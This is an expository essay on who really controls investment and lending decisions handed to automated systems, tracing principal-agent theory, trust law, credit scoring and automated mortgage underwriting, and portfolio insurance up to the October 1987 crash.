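# Handing investment and lending decisions to automated systems, and who ends up in control

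## What it means to hand over a financial decision, and how to tell who controls it

Investors, lenders and brokers have always let other people make some of their decisions. Since the 1950s they have also used automated systems: formulas that score loan applicants, programs that buy and sell shares, written rules that fix what a fund holds, online services that manage clients' savings and, most recently, AI agents. AI agents are systems that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as placing trades. The principal is the person or organisation whose money or decision it is, and the delegate is whoever or whatever takes the decision over. Economists usually call the delegate an "agent", but that word is now easily confused with AI agents. The principal gives the delegate discretion, which is the freedom to decide a particular case on one's own judgement.

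A saver who no longer wants to pick her own shares could use an adviser who sends suggestions and waits for her approval, or a fund manager who trades for her without asking. She could also buy an index fund, which holds whatever shares are on a published list, so nobody judges individual shares for her. In each case, she is acting on a performance promise, the claim that the delegate will do better, faster or more cheaply than she would. The money remains hers, and she can normally take it back.

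Her control over which shares she owns is harder to judge from the paperwork. If she approves every suggestion from the adviser without reading it, the adviser picks her shares just as the fund manager would. The index fund leaves the choice to the people who draw up the list of shares and can change it.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) provides the standard terms for this gap. Formal authority is the right to decide, under a contract or the law. Real authority is effective control over decisions. A principal can have formal authority while her delegate has real authority. She can always reverse the delegate's proposal, but if the delegate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, she will approve it unexamined because she might well pick something worse.

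Their model has several options that look alike at first, at least one of them so bad that choosing blind is worse than doing nothing. Each party investigates, and learns either everything about the options or nothing. The principal succeeds with probability E and the delegate with probability e. Her favourite option is worth B to her. The delegate's favourite may be a different one, and is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. If she keeps the authority, she takes her own favourite when she is informed and otherwise accepts the delegate's suggestion, so she can expect

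E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB.

If she hands the authority over, the delegate decides whenever it is informed, and her own knowledge counts only when the delegate has found nothing:

e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B.

(The full model also subtracts what each party's investigating costs.)

Suppose the saver has a 0.3 chance of finding the best option, which is worth 100 to her. A human manager's favourites are worth 80 to her. He has a 0.9 chance of finding one if he has authority, but only 0.6 if he doesn't, because a manager has less reason to look for ideas that the client may reject. If she keeps the authority, she relies on him only when her own search fails, and gets 30 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 80 = 63.6 on average. If she hands it over, she relies on her own search only when his fails, and gets 72 + 0.1 × 30 = 75. She therefore does better by giving up the right to overrule him, even though his choices are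 on average worse for her than her own. She would still get 72 if she stopped investigating after handing over the authority.

Even while the contract gives her the sole right to decide, the manager decides 42% of cases (0.7 × 0.6). She decides 30%, and in the remaining 28% neither has found anything, so the money stays where it is. The manager therefore makes about 58% of the decisions that either of them makes.

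The numbers are invented, and other numbers can reverse the result. If the manager's choices were worth only 50 to her, she should keep the authority (51 against 48). She should also keep it if she found the best option six times in ten and his chances stayed the same (79.2 against 78), which fits Aghion and Tirole's conclusion that a very well-informed principal should not delegate. An average of 80 can also include a small chance of ruin. Aghion and Tirole give that as a reason to keep formal authority, because in some circumstances the delegate might impose a very bad decision.

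Effective control can shift towards the delegate for several reasons, even when the contract stays the same. A principal with too many delegates to watch approves proposals that she would have rejected with more time. The sooner a decision loses its value, the less carefully she checks it. Splitting the returns among many principals can also weaken oversight, since each gains little from checking and would rather leave it to the others.

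In a middle arrangement, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the delegate acts without prior approval, and the principal can intervene afterwards at a cost. She will do so only when the mistake would lose her more than undoing it would cost. A saver who would gain 20 by reversing a trade, but would pay 30 in tax and fees, lets the trade stand.

It is hard to measure who controls a decision. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whom the decisions benefit, who gets courted in an organisation, and how often superiors overrule subordinates. Overrides may be rare because superiors are in control and subordinates don't make proposals they expect to be refused. They may also be rare because the delegate is very good, or because nobody is reading the proposals. One way to tell these last two cases apart is to plant proposals with known flaws and count how many the reviewers catch,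 as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests for AI developers.

### When the delegate is a machine

In the example, the only reason to hand over the decision is that the manager works harder when the client can't overrule him. A program's performance doesn't depend on whether it can be overruled. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, build their model on this difference. The principal weighs an AI system's better-aligned choice against the need to keep a human delegate making an effort, and she is more likely to leave the decision with the human when she wants that effort.

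If the example instead involves a machine that has a 0.9 chance of finding an option whether or not the saver can overrule it, keeping the authority gives her 30 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 80 = 80.4, while handing it over still gives her 75. The difference of 5.4 comes from the 27% of cases in which both find an option, where her choice is worth 20 more than the machine's. On these assumptions she should keep the override, meaning the power to replace the system's decision in a single case, although the machine would still decide 63% of cases.

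So anyone who gives up the power to override a machine needs some other reason, such as speed. If an opportunity will be gone before a person can read about it, requiring their approval first is useless, though the power to halt the system afterwards may still be worth having.

Another is the effort of paying attention. Finding the best option three times in ten takes work, and the better the delegate, the less that work adds. If the saver keeps the authority and uses the manager at 0.6, her own investigating raises her expected result from 48 to 63.6, a gain of 15.6. With the machine, it raises the result from 72 to 80.4, a gain of only 8.4. If she values her time at more than 8.4, she will sensibly stop looking and will then hold a right she never uses. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) on the work of Athey and colleagues describes this risk as people falling "asleep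 at the wheel".

The last reason is evidence that human overrides make results worse. The model assumes that an informed principal is right. Suppose instead that the saver feels sure of herself three times in ten, but that her picks are worth only 60. Keeping the authority then yields 68.4, and handing it over yields 73.8. Her override helps only if her choices are worth more than the machine's, which are worth 80. Whether they are is an empirical question, and experiments on people's trust in algorithms also bear on it. This is the strongest of the three reasons because it alone explains why a principal would be better off without an override. Speed and attention explain only why she may not use one.

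Control can also shift before anyone makes a choice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system can gain real authority by selecting which options a manager sees and framing the trade-offs between them, even while the manager still signs off on the decisions.

### What the contract leaves out

Aghion and Tirole assume that someone holds the right to decide. An earlier paper, Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), explains who holds it when the contract doesn't cover a decision. They divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights of control, which cover everything else. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book. If the publisher then wants a further print run that the contract doesn't provide for, the owner of the printing press decides whether it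 happens. Grossman and Hart virtually define ownership as the right to decide every use of an asset that the owner has not signed away.

The same reasoning applies fairly directly to automated systems. A saver's agreement with an online investment service can list the fees and the funds on offer, but it can't list every event that might occur. If a market closes for a month, or the firm wants to replace its formula with a better one, the system's owner decides what to do, unless the agreement gives that decision to somebody else. The owner is often also the rule-writer, the party that sets the rule the system follows and can change it.

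Residual rights matter most to a principal who cannot easily leave. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant built next to a coal mine under a long-term contract. Ten years later, the plant needs low-ash coal, but the contract doesn't specify ash content, so the mine is entitled to supply cheaper, high-ash coal. The mine's owner can charge a lot to switch, because coal from elsewhere would have to be transported to the plant. A lender that has rebuilt its whole business around one supplier's credit score is in roughly the same position as the plant's owner, who could have guarded against this by buying the mine, or by building at an equal distance from several mines and paying more for transport. Contracts can also shift control when results are poor. Hart cites a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of venture capital deals, in which investors often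 gained votes or control of the board if a start-up's earnings or net worth fell below a set level.

### How trust law came to allow it

Lawyers faced the same problem earlier, in the law of trusts. A trustee manages property for someone else, the beneficiary, and so is already a delegate. For a long time, United States law did not allow the trustee to pass investment decisions on to another person. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* of 1959, an influential summary of the law, stated: "A trustee cannot properly delegate to another power to select investments." A trustee could hire an adviser but had to form an independent judgement on the advice.

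In practice, many trustees did not make investment decisions themselves. Langbein (1994), in *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law*, observed that a trustee who routinely follows an adviser has in reality delegated the choice, whatever the records show. Such a trustee has formal authority without effective control. The ban also led courts to ask whether the trustee had judged independently, when the useful question was whether the trustee had chosen, instructed and monitored the adviser with care. Langbein was not neutral, since he was drafting the statute that would replace the rule, but legislators had been moving away from it for decades. They relaxed it for trustees in the states that adopted a model act of 1964, for charities in 1972, and in 1974 for pension plans, which held about $1.5 trillion by the early 1990s.

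A new *Restatement* dropped the ban on delegation in 1992, and the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that most states have since enacted, followed in 1994. Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) reproduces the model law's delegation rule and the drafters' comments. A trustee may delegate investment if she takes reasonable care in selecting the delegate, setting the scope and terms, and periodically reviewing performance. She is then not liable for the delegate's decisions, and the delegate owes a duty of care directly to the trust. Under the old rule, a Washington court had treated a trustee who delegated as liable for any loss, whether or not the delegation had caused it. The comments add that a trustee could not prudently sign an agreement that left the trust without recourse against reckless mismanagement.

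Britain made a similar change with the Trustee Act 2000, and paid more attention to who writes the rule. According to the *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* (2000), trustees who delegate investment must first write a policy statement, which they can revise later, and the agreement must require the manager to follow it. They may not delegate the decision on who receives the trust's money. The Act is more lenient towards managers on liability. Fund managers' standard terms generally limit the manager's liability and allow conflicts of interest, so trustees may accept such terms where that is reasonably necessary. The *Notes* acknowledge that the power to appoint a manager would otherwise be of little use.

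Palkowski argues in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that a trustee can probably delegate to software under the American act. The act does not define "agent", and Palkowski found no statute that rules AI out. The trustee must still select, limit and monitor the system, and an opaque model makes careful selection harder to prove. The argument is sound on the trustee's duties but weaker on the agent's. The act releases a careful trustee from liability because the agent now owes the trust a duty of care and answers to the courts, and a program can do neither. The beneficiary therefore bears the loss unless the firm behind the program counts as the agent and its terms of service leave it liable.

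### Four questions to ask of any handover

The economics and the law point to the same few facts as the ones that settle who is in control.

1. Who writes the rule that the system follows, and who can change it? Under the British act the trustees write it. The buyer of an index fund accepts a rule that someone else wrote.
2. Who can stop the system, or override it in a single case? The right matters less than whether anyone has the time, the knowledge and the incentive to use it.
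3. Who can leave, and at what cost? Exit means withdrawing the money or the mandate. A principal who can leave cheaply has some hold over a delegate even without an override.
4. Who bears the loss when the system is wrong? A delegate that shares the loss has a reason to take care, and one whose contract excludes liability has less.

The history starts in 1956, when lenders began to replace the loan officer's judgement with a score. It continues with portfolio insurance (trading rules meant to limit losses) before the crash of October 1987, and with the scored mortgages that defaulted in the 2000s. Computers that execute trades come next, followed by index funds, the firms that write the indexes, and the default funds and robo-advisers (services that choose and rebalance a portfolio by algorithm) that now manage many people's savings. The most recent handovers are to machine-learning models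 that make credit decisions and, since 2023, to language models that pick investments and place trades.

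## 1956 to 1995: lenders replace the loan officer's judgement with a score

In the first half of the twentieth century, anyone who wanted a loan from an American bank or department store had to convince its credit manager. The media scholar Josh Lauer explains in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022) that the manager gathered what information there was and tried to work out whether the applicant was organised, mature and responsible. Managers could refuse people they suspected of drinking, and some refused people because of their race, sex or marital status. The lender's owners had formal authority over the money, but nobody at head office had met the applicant, so the manager effectively decided who got a loan.

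Mortgage underwriters, the staff who decide whether a home loan is an acceptable risk, looked at the "three Cs": credit (the record of repaying), capacity (income) and collateral (the house). According to a history of underwriting from Duke University, they followed no fixed sequence of steps and weighed a file's strengths against its weaknesses. Many lenders also gave their staff "knock-out" rules, such as a maximum ratio of debt payments to income, and rejected any applicant who failed one.

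From 1958, scoring began to shift control over lending decisions from the loan officer to the lender's management. Between 1989 and 1995, it shifted much of that control outside the lender, at least in mortgages.

### Fair, Isaac and Company

William Fair and Earl Isaac founded their company in California in 1956 with about $2,400. They were operations researchers, who applied mathematics to practical decisions, and they sold their services to any business with a suitable problem. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, reconstructs the firm's history largely from interviews with its former staff. The firm wrote to fifty of the country's top consumer lenders to explain how statistics could help them choose borrowers, and only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. Fair, Isaac installed its first scorecards there in 1958, and by 1960 it had built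 a system for the company's 800 offices.

David Durand had already applied statistics to the choice of borrowers in a 1941 report, and in the 1950s the mail-order firm Spiegel's ran its own scoring system, with teams of women working through boxes of punch cards. Fair, Isaac turned scoring into a product that it could build for one lender after another. The clerks who would use it had no statistical training and no calculators. They could add up a column of numbers but could not be expected to multiply, so the whole system had to fit on a printed card.

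### How a scorecard works

To build a card, an analyst took a sample of the lender's past loans, usually from a couple of branches that management considered typical. Each file had to show what the lender knew when the borrower applied and how the loan had turned out. The analyst then labelled each loan good or bad. One lender might call a loan bad after a single missed payment, and another only after three months of missed payments.

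Building a scorecard was slow manual work. Analysts photographed handwritten records page by page and shipped the film to California, where women working at home coded them for a few cents a file. Former coders told Poon that this required interpretation because lenders kept payment logs differently. A good deal of human judgement therefore went into a scorecard before anyone used it. Loan officers' past decisions also shaped the sample, since applicants they had turned down left no repayment record.

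Next, the analyst compared the good loans with the bad ones to find which facts about an applicant predicted repayment, and gave each possible answer a number of points. The clerk looked up the points for each answer and added them. The total tracks the odds of repayment, meaning the number of good loans for every bad one. Suppose that 600 points means odds of 30 to 1, and that every 20 points doubles the odds. Then

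odds = 30 × 2^((score − 600) / 20),

or, turned round,

score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds / 30).

The score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the odds (the "log-odds"), so the points for each answer can be added together. If homeowners repay at twice the odds of otherwise similar renters, owning a home adds 20 points. If a history of late payment cuts the odds to a quarter, it subtracts 40. The comparison has to be between otherwise similar applicants because the facts overlap. Young applicants, for example, are also less likely to own a home or to have held a job for long, and a loan officer may mark them down three times for what is largely one fact. The analyst avoids this by setting the points for all the answers together.

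Finally, management chooses a cut-off. Say a good loan earns the lender $100 and a bad one loses $6,000. It takes 60 good loans to pay for one bad loan, so the lender breaks even at odds of 60 to 1. That is double the odds at 600, so the cut-off is 620. At 600 points the lender would lose about $97 per loan on average, and at 640 it would make about $50. (The scale is illustrative, and it is a coincidence that the number 620 also comes up in mortgage lending below.)

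The lender refuses applicants who score 600 points, even though 30 out of 31 would repay. The lender can't tell from the score which one will default, and it would lose more on that loan than it would earn on the other 30.

The cut-off also gave managers a control they had lacked with loan officers. If bad loans became twice as expensive, head office could raise the cut-off to 640 and change every branch's decisions at once. Fair, Isaac built each card from one lender's files, at a cost of about $32,000, and considered it valid only for that lender. The same person could be a good risk at one company and a poor risk at another. The early scorecard returned effective control from the loan officer, as delegate, to the lender, as principal. An outside firm supplied the formula, but the lender set the cut-off and could stop using the card.

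### The promises and the early evidence

Fair, Isaac promised a lender either 20–30% fewer delinquent loans at the same volume of lending, or 20–30% more lending at the same rate of delinquency. These figures come from *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations* (2004) by Fishelson-Holstine, then the company's vice-president of research and development. The company also promised faster decisions, consistent treatment of similar applicants and less room for prejudice. Few lenders were persuaded until the early 1970s, when bank credit cards had become well established. By the end of the decade, according to Fishelson-Holstine, 60% of the largest banks and 70% of finance companies used scoring for at least one kind of credit.

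Many lenders paid for scorecards, which is some evidence that they worked, but the 20–30% figures come from the vendor. *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages*, a Federal Reserve study by Avery, Bostic and colleagues published in July 1996, found that scores were useful for gauging the relative risk of mortgage borrowers. One analyst said in American Banker's *Fed Gives a Boost to Credit Scoring in Home Loans* that there could be no better third-party endorsement. The finding supports the claim that scores rank borrowers usefully, but not the stronger claim that they do so better than a good underwriter. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the dominant buyers of American mortgages from lenders, ran their own experiments and found that statistical models predicted default more accurately than human underwriters did. That result is plausible, but both companies were promoting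 such models at the time.

The promise of less prejudice is harder to assess. When Senator Carol Moseley Braun asked the two companies for assurances that automated decisions would be good for borrowers, Freddie Mac replied in 1996 with what *Automated Underwriting*, a paper for a Harvard symposium, calls "a set of promises". The company later reported that its model predicted default well for black, Hispanic and white borrowers alike. The fair-lending consultant Calvin Bradford was not reassured, and gave a deliberately extreme example in the San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003). Of 100,000 applicants, 30,000 score below 620, including all 10,000 minority applicants but only 20,000 of the 90,000 white applicants. One in ten of the low scorers in each group will default. A cut-off at 620 therefore turns away 9,000 minority applicants who would have repaid, or 90% of all minority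 applicants, and 18,000 such white applicants, or 20%. Freddie Mac and Bradford could both be right, because a low score in this example means the same risk for both groups, yet a minority applicant is four and a half times as likely as a white one to be refused a loan they would have repaid.

### A legal preference for scoring

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds. Including age posed a problem for scoring firms because it helps predict repayment. Congress let lenders use age in a scoring system that was "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as the system did not count old age against an applicant. Under Regulation B, the Federal Reserve's rules for applying the Act, developers had to build these systems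 by comparing creditworthy applicants with uncreditworthy ones, test them by accepted statistical methods and retest them from time to time. The rules classed any other way of deciding as "judgmental". In MBA NewsLink's *MBA Premier Member Profile*, FICO, formerly Fair, Isaac, still uses the regulatory phrase to vouch for its score.

The law made a score safer to rely on than an employee's opinion, though it didn't require anyone to use one. A lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons. Credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from many lenders, supply the four factors that most affected a score, and the lender may pass these on as its reasons, according to the FTC's *Prepared Statement of The Federal Trade Commission on Credit Scoring* (2000). The lender can therefore explain a refusal without knowing the formula behind the score.

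Overrides became riskier. Bank examiners check how often employees lend to someone below the cut-off or refuse someone above it, and they treat a high number as a possible sign of discrimination. In a case settled in 1999, the Justice Department complained that Deposit Guaranty Bank let its loan officers override the score freely. The examiners' concern is reasonable, because overrides can let prejudice back in. But it means that an employee has to justify disagreeing with the score and usually doesn't have to justify following it.

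### One score for every lender

A lender's files covered only its own customers, so a custom scorecard was of little use for judging strangers. The credit bureaus had records on nearly everyone who borrowed. In the late 1970s Fair, Isaac began to build scorecards from bureau data alone, at first to help banks choose who should get credit card offers. In 1989 it released a general-purpose score, which a credit bureau computed from its own files and sold to any lender. The industry soon called it the FICO score. By 1991 all three national bureaus had a version.

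The bureaus had been reluctant to offer the score, so Fair, Isaac first sold the idea to the biggest lenders, who then told the bureaus to supply it. When one bureau, TRW, tried to back out of the negotiations, lenders threatened to take their business elsewhere. Fair, Isaac also scaled the three versions of the score so that a given number meant the same level of risk at each bureau. A lender could now change bureaus without changing its cut-off, but for some years no other scoring firm had a product at all three.

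Small lenders gained most from the FICO score, since many had too few past loans or too little money to develop a custom scorecard. Lenders that used the FICO score gave up a formula fitted to their own customers. They still chose the cut-off, and had reason to check it against their own records, because the odds of repayment at a given score vary between lenders and over time.

### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made scoring hard to refuse

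Congress chartered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to keep money flowing into home loans. They buy mortgages from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee the payments to investors. Many lenders need the cash from selling one loan to make the next, so they care a great deal about what the two companies will buy.

Before the 1990s the companies controlled loan quality through thick books of guidelines. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) reports that lenders read the same guidelines so differently that one lender's "A-minus" loan looked like another's "B", and that mortgage brokers, who earned commission, would "cleanse" an applicant's credit report before anyone else saw it. Some early software only copied human experts. John Straka, then at Freddie Mac, wrote in a 2000 review, quoted by Poon, that by the mid-1990s such systems had mostly lost out to statistical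 scoring or begun to turn into it, because scoring modelled the likelihood of default directly. Freddie Mac could have built its own measure of credit history from raw bureau data, but it chose the FICO score, which brokers could not alter, and apparently never told Fair, Isaac why.

Freddie Mac wrote to lenders on 11 July 1995, asking them to add bureau scores to their usual review of an applicant's credit history and to look most closely at people with poor scores, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. Its rough minimum for a prime loan was a score of 660, and lenders later used the same cutoff to define the subprime loans that defaulted in large numbers after 2006. Freddie Mac reported that borrowers below 620 were 18 times as likely to go into foreclosure as those above 660.

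Fannie Mae then had little choice, because lenders could sell their high-scoring loans to Freddie Mac and send the rest to Fannie Mae. A former Fair, Isaac specialist told Poon that this was already happening. That October, Fannie Mae sent lenders its own eight-page letter, warning them not to treat the company as a "dumping ground" for their riskiest loans, according to American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring*. Fannie Mae also argued in the letter that the small fraction of loans with particularly low scores accounted for about half of all defaults.

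The letters did not require a FICO score for every mortgage application, although some later accounts, including Marketplace's, say they did. American Banker expected Fannie Mae to require scoring only "perhaps eventually". But Fannie Mae would soon demand the borrower's name and Social Security number with every loan file so that it could look up the score itself. Its chairman had promised not to make lenders buy back existing loans that failed the new test, but the letter limited that promise to a transitional period. Freddie Mac already used scores in its quality checks. Lenders were free to ignore scores, but their two main customers would still use them to judge the loans. American Banker concluded that lenders "don't have any genuine alternatives".

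In the same year Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter. Both programs took in details of the borrower, the property and the loan, and returned a recommendation rather than just a score. Loan Prospector used a formula that lenders could not see, and usually returned either "accept" or "caution". A caution meant that a person had to underwrite the loan.

*Mortgage Automation Threat* (Feldman, 1996), a Minneapolis Fed article, explained how the two companies could use their buying power to spread these systems. They waived some of the financial commitments they normally required of a lender if the loan went through their software, and no rival software firm could match that offer. A lender that had built one system into its business would also find it expensive to switch, like the power plant beside the coal mine in Hart's lecture.

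Even so, lenders adopted automated underwriting more slowly than the trade press expected. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, found that a Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in late 1995, and that neither company would accept the other's approvals. One lender said, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." In the first half of 1997 lenders put less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system. During the refinancing boom of 1998, lenders would have had to hire large numbers of underwriters if they hadn't automated, and by 2001 the share had risen to just over 60%. The two companies' buying power made scores hard to avoid, but most lenders seem to have handed the rest of the decision to automated systems only when applications surged.

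### What the new rules did to lending

Loan Prospector applied new statistical rules from the start, whereas Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's old guidelines until about 1997. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used this difference to measure the effect of the new rules, comparing the first lenders to adopt each system. Both groups had automated, so any difference between them should come from the rules. The lenders mostly chose the system of the company they already sold loans to, which makes it less likely that the more aggressive lenders had all chosen Loan Prospector.

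The study covers about 675,000 home-purchase loans from 1992 to 1996, and compares borrowers in the same postal district, year and income group. After lenders adopted Loan Prospector, the share of loans worth over two and a half times the borrower's income rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 22%, for richer and poorer borrowers alike. Manual guidelines had generally capped debt payments at 36% of income, but Loan Prospector accepted some borrowers at up to 72% if they had other strengths, such as a large deposit. The effect was close to zero for loans that other rules still constrained, such as those that lenders sold to Fannie Mae, as one would expect if Loan Prospector's rules caused the rise.

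Speed, the benefit that lenders had heard most about, improved less than they might have hoped. Loans closed 3.6 days sooner with Loan Prospector.

House prices had also risen by an extra 1.8% by 1996 where the early Loan Prospector lenders had a market share 4.4 percentage points higher (one standard deviation). Prices in different counties began to move together more closely if lenders in both used the system, though the effect was small, about one percentage point of correlation for a typical difference in exposure. The mechanism is that a change to a shared formula reaches every lender that uses it on the same day, whereas many mistakes cancel out when hundreds of loan officers each make their own.

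The size of the national effect is disputed. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan extrapolate to a 16% rise in American house prices between 1993 and 2005, on assumptions they call strong. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*, conclude that the technology mostly improved lending and that rising prices led to larger mortgages. They rely partly on the assumption that lenders adopted the systems immediately, which the usage figures contradict. The local effects look solid, but the 16% estimate is much less certain.

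### Who wrote the rule by the end of 1995

When a lender hoped to sell a mortgage, outside companies now wrote the rule for assessing it. Fair, Isaac wrote the formula for the score. Freddie Mac decided how much the score counted alongside income, deposit and other factors, and could change that weighting for all the lenders using its system at once. Fannie Mae had the same power over its own system.

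The lender kept its formal authority. It could have a person underwrite a loan that Loan Prospector had marked "caution", and it could lend on whatever terms it liked if it kept the loan on its own books. Some lenders voluntarily gave up part of that freedom by running every application through one of the systems, including those for loans they never meant to sell. The companies that wrote the mortgage rules guaranteed the loans they bought, so they had a reason to get the rules right, whereas Fair, Isaac had only its reputation and future sales at stake.

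Borrowers had no say in the scoring, and for years they could not see their scores, because contracts with the bureaus or the score's developer barred lenders from disclosing them. When the online lender E-Loan tried to show customers their scores in 2000, the bureau Equifax cut off service to the company.

Even the companies that had chosen the score soon found it hard to remove. Fannie Mae stopped using FICO in Desktop Underwriter's own calculation in 2000, but lenders still had to submit a score with each loan, probably because investors used it to compare pools of mortgages. Lenders put about two-thirds of new American mortgages through Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems in 2023. In July 2026, Freddie Mac was still publishing data to help the industry move off "Classic FICO" (*Historical FICO® Score 10T and VantageScore® 4.0 Credit Scores Now Available*, 2026).

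## 1976 to 1987: portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

A trading rule responds to prices, and its trades can move those prices, whereas refusing one loan applicant on the basis of a scorecard does not change the next applicant's score. In the 1980s, American pension funds let a trading rule sold as portfolio insurance determine how much stock they held. On 19 October 1987, the funds following the rule needed to sell far more stock than other investors would buy, and American share prices had their largest one-day fall on record.

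### What the pension funds bought

Hayne Leland, a finance professor at Berkeley, had the idea for portfolio insurance during a sleepless night in September 1976, according to the South China Morning Post. He realised that a put option, which is the right to sell a stock at a fixed price on a certain date, works like an insurance policy. The holder pays a premium and keeps any gains, but can still sell at the fixed price if the stock falls. In *Alternative Paths to Portfolio Insurance*, his colleague Mark Rubinstein later defined true portfolio insurance as a position with no chance of a loss, and noted that a suitable put would provide it.

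Puts were expensive, and investors could not always find the ones they needed. Leland and Rubinstein used the theory of option pricing to imitate a put by moving money between stocks and Treasury bills (short-term government debt). The fund sells stocks as prices fall and buys them as prices rise. Dybvig writes the intended result as

final value = max(floor, k × starting value × M),

where M is the market's final level divided by its starting level, and k is a number below 1. Suppose a fund of 100 has a floor of 95, and k is 0.96. If the market rises 20%, the fund ends at 115.2 instead of 120. If the market falls 20%, it ends at 95 instead of 80.

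Unlike the holder of a real put, a fund using portfolio insurance had no other investor who had agreed to bear the loss, so it had to find a buyer each time it needed to sell.

The two professors and John O'Brien, who developed financial products for a brokerage, opened Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates (LOR) in Los Angeles in 1981. Business was slow until they began to use stock-index futures, which exchanges introduced in 1982. These are contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500, which tracks 500 large American companies. A fund that sells them gains when the index falls, which offsets the loss on its shares. Selling futures was faster and cheaper than selling hundreds of stocks, and the fund could keep its shares. In March 1984 the manufacturer Manville put its entire $350 million pension fund into an LOR program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leland O'Brien's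 Image Marred in 'Meltdown'* (1987).

Clients could usually choose a maximum loss of 5% to 10% and still gain from a rising market. Accounts differ on whether LOR was frank about the cost. In Derivatives Strategy's *Hall of Fame 2000* (2000), Rubinstein insisted that the firm had told clients they would earn less in a rising market, and had compared the shortfall to an insurance premium. Bruce Jacobs, a money manager and longstanding critic, replied that advertisements had promised an extra 1% or 2% a year, and that the simulations behind them covered a decade in which stocks did badly.

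Many funds also took more risk because they felt protected. The Brady Commission, which investigated the crash for the President, found that pension managers who adopted the strategy typically bought more stock, expecting to get out quickly if prices fell (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988). It estimated that $60 billion to $90 billion was under portfolio insurance by October 1987, after growing more than fourfold that year. LOR managed only about $6 billion itself, but firms using its system managed another $24 billion. Fortune's *The Great Crash* (1987) put the insured total at about 2% of the value of all American stock.

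### The arithmetic of the rule

Constant-proportion portfolio insurance is a simpler relative of LOR's product. It sets the stock holding by

stocks = multiplier × (fund value − floor).

A fund of 100 with a floor of 80 and a multiplier of 4 holds 4 × (100 − 80) = 80 in stocks and 20 in cash. If stocks fall 10%, the stocks are worth 72 and the fund 92. The rule now allows only 4 × (92 − 80) = 48 in stocks, so the fund must sell 24. The real programs required similar sales. According to the Task Force, a typical model required selling more than 20% of the portfolio after a 10% fall.

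The amount to sell is

multiplier × (multiplier − 1) × (fund value − floor) × percentage fall,

or 4 × 3 × 20 × 10% = 24. With a multiplier of 2, the fund would start with half as much stock but would have to sell only 4, a sixth as much.

The rule works for one fund in a calm market. The floor of 80 holds as long as the fund can trade before stocks have dropped 25%, which would reduce its 80 of stocks to 60. This protection costs the fund money when prices recover. If stocks return to their old level after the fund has sold 24 of stock, the fund is worth only 97.3, because it held less stock on the way up.

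When many funds follow the rule, their sales lower the price, and the rule then requires more sales. If the first round of selling pushes stocks down another 5%, each fund must sell a further 7.2. Delay makes the required sales much larger. If a fund can't complete its first sale and stocks fall another 15% while it waits, its stocks are worth 61.2 and the whole fund 81.2. It may then hold only 4.8 in stocks, so it must sell 56.4. If it had sold the 24 on time, it would now need to sell 21.6.

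Rubinstein recalled in 2000 that after he and Leland had talked for about ten minutes in 1976, one of them asked, "Gee, what happens if everybody wants to do this?" They expected prices to become more volatile, which Rubinstein did not think was necessarily bad, but they did not expect a crash.

### The crash

Prices began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, after the government announced a larger trade deficit than investors had expected and members of Congress proposed to end tax benefits for takeovers. By Friday's close the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost about 10%. The Task Force calculated that the insurers (the firms running the programs) should have sold at least $12 billion of stock or equivalent futures by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client that had followed its adviser exactly learned over the weekend that it should sell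 70% of its remaining stocks on Monday. Other traders understood the strategy and could see that the insurers were behind, so they had reason to sell first and buy back later at a lower price.

On Monday 19 October the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6%, and S&P 500 futures fell 29%. Portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of futures, over 40% of the volume excluding trades by the futures exchange's own floor traders. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of the just under $21 billion of shares sold on the New York Stock Exchange. They would have sold several times as much if they had fully followed their formulas.

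The selling came in bursts. In *Testimony of David S. Ruder* (Ruder, 1988), the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, gave the Senate his staff's figures. Trades in whole baskets of stocks, including the insurers' sales, made up 14.7% of the New York exchange's volume that day. Between 1 and 2 p.m., however, portfolio insurance and index arbitrage accounted for more than 40% of trading in S&P 500 stocks.

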